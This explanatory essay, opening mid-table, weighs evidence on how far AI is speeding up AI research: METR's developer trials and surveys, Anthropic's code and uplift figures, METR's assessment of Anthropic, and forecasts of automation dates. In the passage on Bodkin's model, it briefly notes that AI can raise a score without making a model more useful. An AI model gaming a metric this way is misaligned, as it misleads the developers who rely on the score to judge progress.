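| Speedup of overall progress | How much faster AI systems improve | Usually smaller than the multiplier, because progress also depends on computation |

Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI now writes 90% of the code. If planning and checking that code takes half as long as writing it did, the researcher saves a quarter of their time, and the uplift is 1.33. If labour and computation for experiments matter equally, algorithms improve 1.15 times as fast. If algorithms account for half of all progress, AI systems improve only 8% faster.

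### Trials and surveys of developers

In the best-known early measurement, AI made programmers slower. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR 2026). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

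METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). This means they worked 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast with AI as without it, but neither result is clearly different from no effect.

METR considers the second trial unreliable and thinks it probably underestimates how much AI speeds up developers. Between 30% and 50% of the developers left some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

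Surveys avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but they depend on people judging its effect correctly. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because AI makes minor tasks quick to do. For example, a researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but adds little to the project.

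Value matches the research multiplier better, though even these answers may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value.

### Code and uplift at Anthropic

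Anthropic's models had written more than 80% of the code it merged by mid-2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The company's engineers were merging about eight times as much code as they had before AI agents became common, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Gains on single tasks can be larger. On an internal test of making training code run faster, Anthropic's models went from a threefold speedup in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026.

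Kwa calculated the overall uplift for a researcher who produces eight times as much code with AI, used to spend half their time coding, and gets no help with other work. If coding and other work carry equal weight, the uplift is the square root of eight, or about 2.8. It barely changes if the two kinds of work substitute for each other more or less easily. When other work is a tight bottleneck, researchers spend less time coding and more on the bottleneck, so each hour of coding must have become far more productive to yield eight times the code.

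The same calculation also tests ρ, the parameter for bottlenecks between tasks, which Davidson set at −0.5 on weak evidence. Kwa finds that a value close to Davidson's implies that an hour of coding produces 12.5 times as much code as before and that researchers spend 32% of their time coding. A value below −1 would imply that coding is more than 23 times as fast and takes less than 17% of researchers' time, which Kwa considers implausible. Davidson's guess therefore passes this test, at least for the split between coding and other work.

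Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is lower, about 2.5, because the new code may be worth less per line. AI probably helps most with code where mistakes matter little, and it tends to write more lines to do the same thing. Developers in METR's first trial wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the uplift falls to around 2.

Anthropic's staff gave higher figures, with an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey from April 2026 cited by the AI Futures Project. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey at the company for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt interprets an uplift of 4 to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy keeping its AI or losing it and having its technical staff do four hours of work in every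 hour. He thought an uplift that large very unlikely.

That definition requires a larger speedup than four times as many researchers would provide. Under Davidson's penalty for duplicated work, making every researcher four times as fast has about the same effect as having eight times as many.

### The 26% of work that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closer to measuring the share of tasks automated. The company estimates that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which people still supervised.

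If AI had fully taken over 26% of research tasks, Davidson's formula would give a multiplier between 1.35 and 2.5. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is at the top of that range. But work that Claude leads under supervision still takes up people's time, so 26% may overstate automation in Davidson's sense. That figure also leaves out the help AI gives with work that people lead. This help must have been substantial in February, when Claude led almost nothing but already wrote much of the code.

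The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects to inferring faster progress from such figures at all. Many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much their users have gained. However many tasks AI does, he expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify well enough to hand over. In the model, that work is part of the share 1 − x, and the disagreement is over whether this share can keep shrinking. He also argues that individual researchers can become more productive while their field slows down, because researchers using similar AI models pursue similar ideas. Measuring the field's progress directly would capture such a slowdown, which figures on individual productivity miss.

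### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free.

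The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

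The estimate depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the public models alone could also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old pace.

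METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The 80% is the weakest number in the assessment because there is no comparable company without AI to measure Anthropic against, and outsiders can't check METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors.

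Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, with the caveat that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

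Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's figure of 80% for AI's share of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computation for experiments, and that computation also contributes to the speedup. Counting it separately reduces AI's share to less than half. A simple calculation gives a similar result. In Greenblatt's formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45, so if both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

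Tadepalli's accounting fits Davidson's model better than METR's does, because Davidson's model treats extra spending as separate from the research feedback. But Tadepalli's accounting starts from Anthropic's incentives, and its result depends on how much computation for experiments actually grew.

### Why faster progress needs a larger multiplier

Lifland and colleagues combined METR's two figures to estimate that AI caused a 1.7-fold speedup. This is close to 2^0.8, which attributes 80% of the doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale. The same method converts METR's range of 1.3 to 3 into AI-caused speedups of 1.2 to 2.4.

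If the research multiplier were 1.7, Davidson's formula would imply that AI does 41% of research tasks (1 − 1/1.7) at the minimum effect and 16% (1 − 1/1.7^(1/3)) at the maximum. Anthropic's 26% is between the two, so the figures look consistent.

But 1.7 is a speedup of progress, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the multiplier behind it must be larger. AI researchers speed up only the algorithms, not the growth of training compute. Doubling overall progress therefore takes algorithms that improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which is what one would expect if algorithms normally account for between half and two thirds of progress. In general,

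speedup of algorithms = 1 + (speedup of overall progress − 1)/(algorithms' normal share of progress)

If labour and experiments matter equally and computation for experiments does not grow any faster, the multiplier on labour has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms. The table applies both steps. The results are rough estimates and assume that each point on the capability index takes the same proportional increase in effective compute.

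| Interpretation | Speedup of algorithms | Multiplier on research labour | Share of tasks AI must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 taken directly as the multiplier | – | 1.7 | 16% to 41% |
| Progress 1.3 times as fast because of AI (from METR's 1.4) | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 | 22% to 62% |
| Progress 1.7 times as fast because of AI | 2.1 to 2.4 | 4.2 to 5.8 | 38% to 83% |

In the last row, 26% is too little to explain a speedup of 1.7, even if abundant AI labour has its maximum effect. Either AI contributes a great deal to work that people lead, or the speedup it causes is smaller than 1.7. The middle row starts from METR's estimate with all developers' models included. It agrees well with Kwa's July uplift of 2.5 and with the 26%, and Tadepalli's accounting gives almost the same result. This agreement doesn't rule out the larger figure, because Anthropic's newer internal models may have raised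 the uplift since July.

The required multiplier also grows over time because of diminishing returns. Cotra estimates that a doubling caused entirely by AI needs a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times at first, and perhaps 10 times after several months. The later figure is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report, although developers have overestimated such gains before.

Mistaking a labour uplift for a speedup in overall progress makes AI's effect look too large. Before METR's assessment, Greenblatt had privately estimated a labour uplift of 1.7, according to the AI Futures Project. By his own formula, that means algorithms improve 1.34 times as fast and overall progress is only about 1.2 times as fast. This is consistent with the speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 that Mowshowitz says Greenblatt expected for 2026. METR's assessment implied a speedup of 1.7 in overall progress,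 which is a much larger effect than a labour uplift of 1.7.

The two rows based on progress both suggest that AI could do more than 20% of research tasks by late 2026. Only about a tenth of the simulations in Davidson's standard Monte Carlo reached that point by then. The fastest tenth reach full automation by August 2029 with the feedback, and between about 2031 and 2034 without it. If the world is following a path like theirs, the feedback brings full automation forward by years, but full automation comes before 2036 with or without it.

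### Forecasts after the assessment

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with such AI would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI, their closest milestone to full automation, before 2028. They said METR's assessment was the largest single reason their forecasts had moved earlier.

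They used several methods:

| Method | Date of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth of self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
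| Davidson's toy model, if software progress can sustain itself | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out any further speedup from automation. They reach 2027 or 2028 by continuing recent trends, so these early dates do not require the feedback to get stronger. The dates do depend on the trends lasting, and the faster pace may be due to AI.

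METR's estimate affects the last method most directly. The forecasters left the parameters of the AI Futures Model unchanged and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Few simulations met this condition, because the model gave so large a speedup a very low probability. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, the forecast date moved later. A forecast based on so small a share of a model's simulations is fragile, since those simulations may match the required speedups for the wrong reasons. If AI's share of the acceleration is as low as Tadepalli argues, the forecasters would keep different simulations, probably with later dates.

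Ron Bodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, replied that AI's research judgement will improve faster at some tasks than at others. In Bodkin's model, researchers first test ideas in small experiments and then run the best one at full scale. AI can practise judging which small results will hold up at scale, because the large run gives a clear answer. Judging whether a higher score makes a model more useful is harder to learn, because usefulness is difficult to measure and AI can find ways to raise the score without improving it.

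Bodkin keeps the AI Futures Project's assumption that the first skill improves by three standard deviations for every year of progress at the 2025 pace, but assumes that the second improves by only half a standard deviation. Under these assumptions, Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in February 2029. If both skills improve at the faster rate, it arrives in June 2027, so slower progress in one kind of judgement delays it by 20 months.

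The half standard deviation is an assumption, and METR's assessment can't test it because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where Bodkin also expects AI to improve quickly. The objection is still a good reason to doubt the 2027 dates, but it gives much less reason to doubt full automation by 2036. Bodkin's slower date is almost seven years before then, so judgement would have to improve far more slowly, or some other bottleneck appear, to delay full automation past 2036.

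In a discussion reported by Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.
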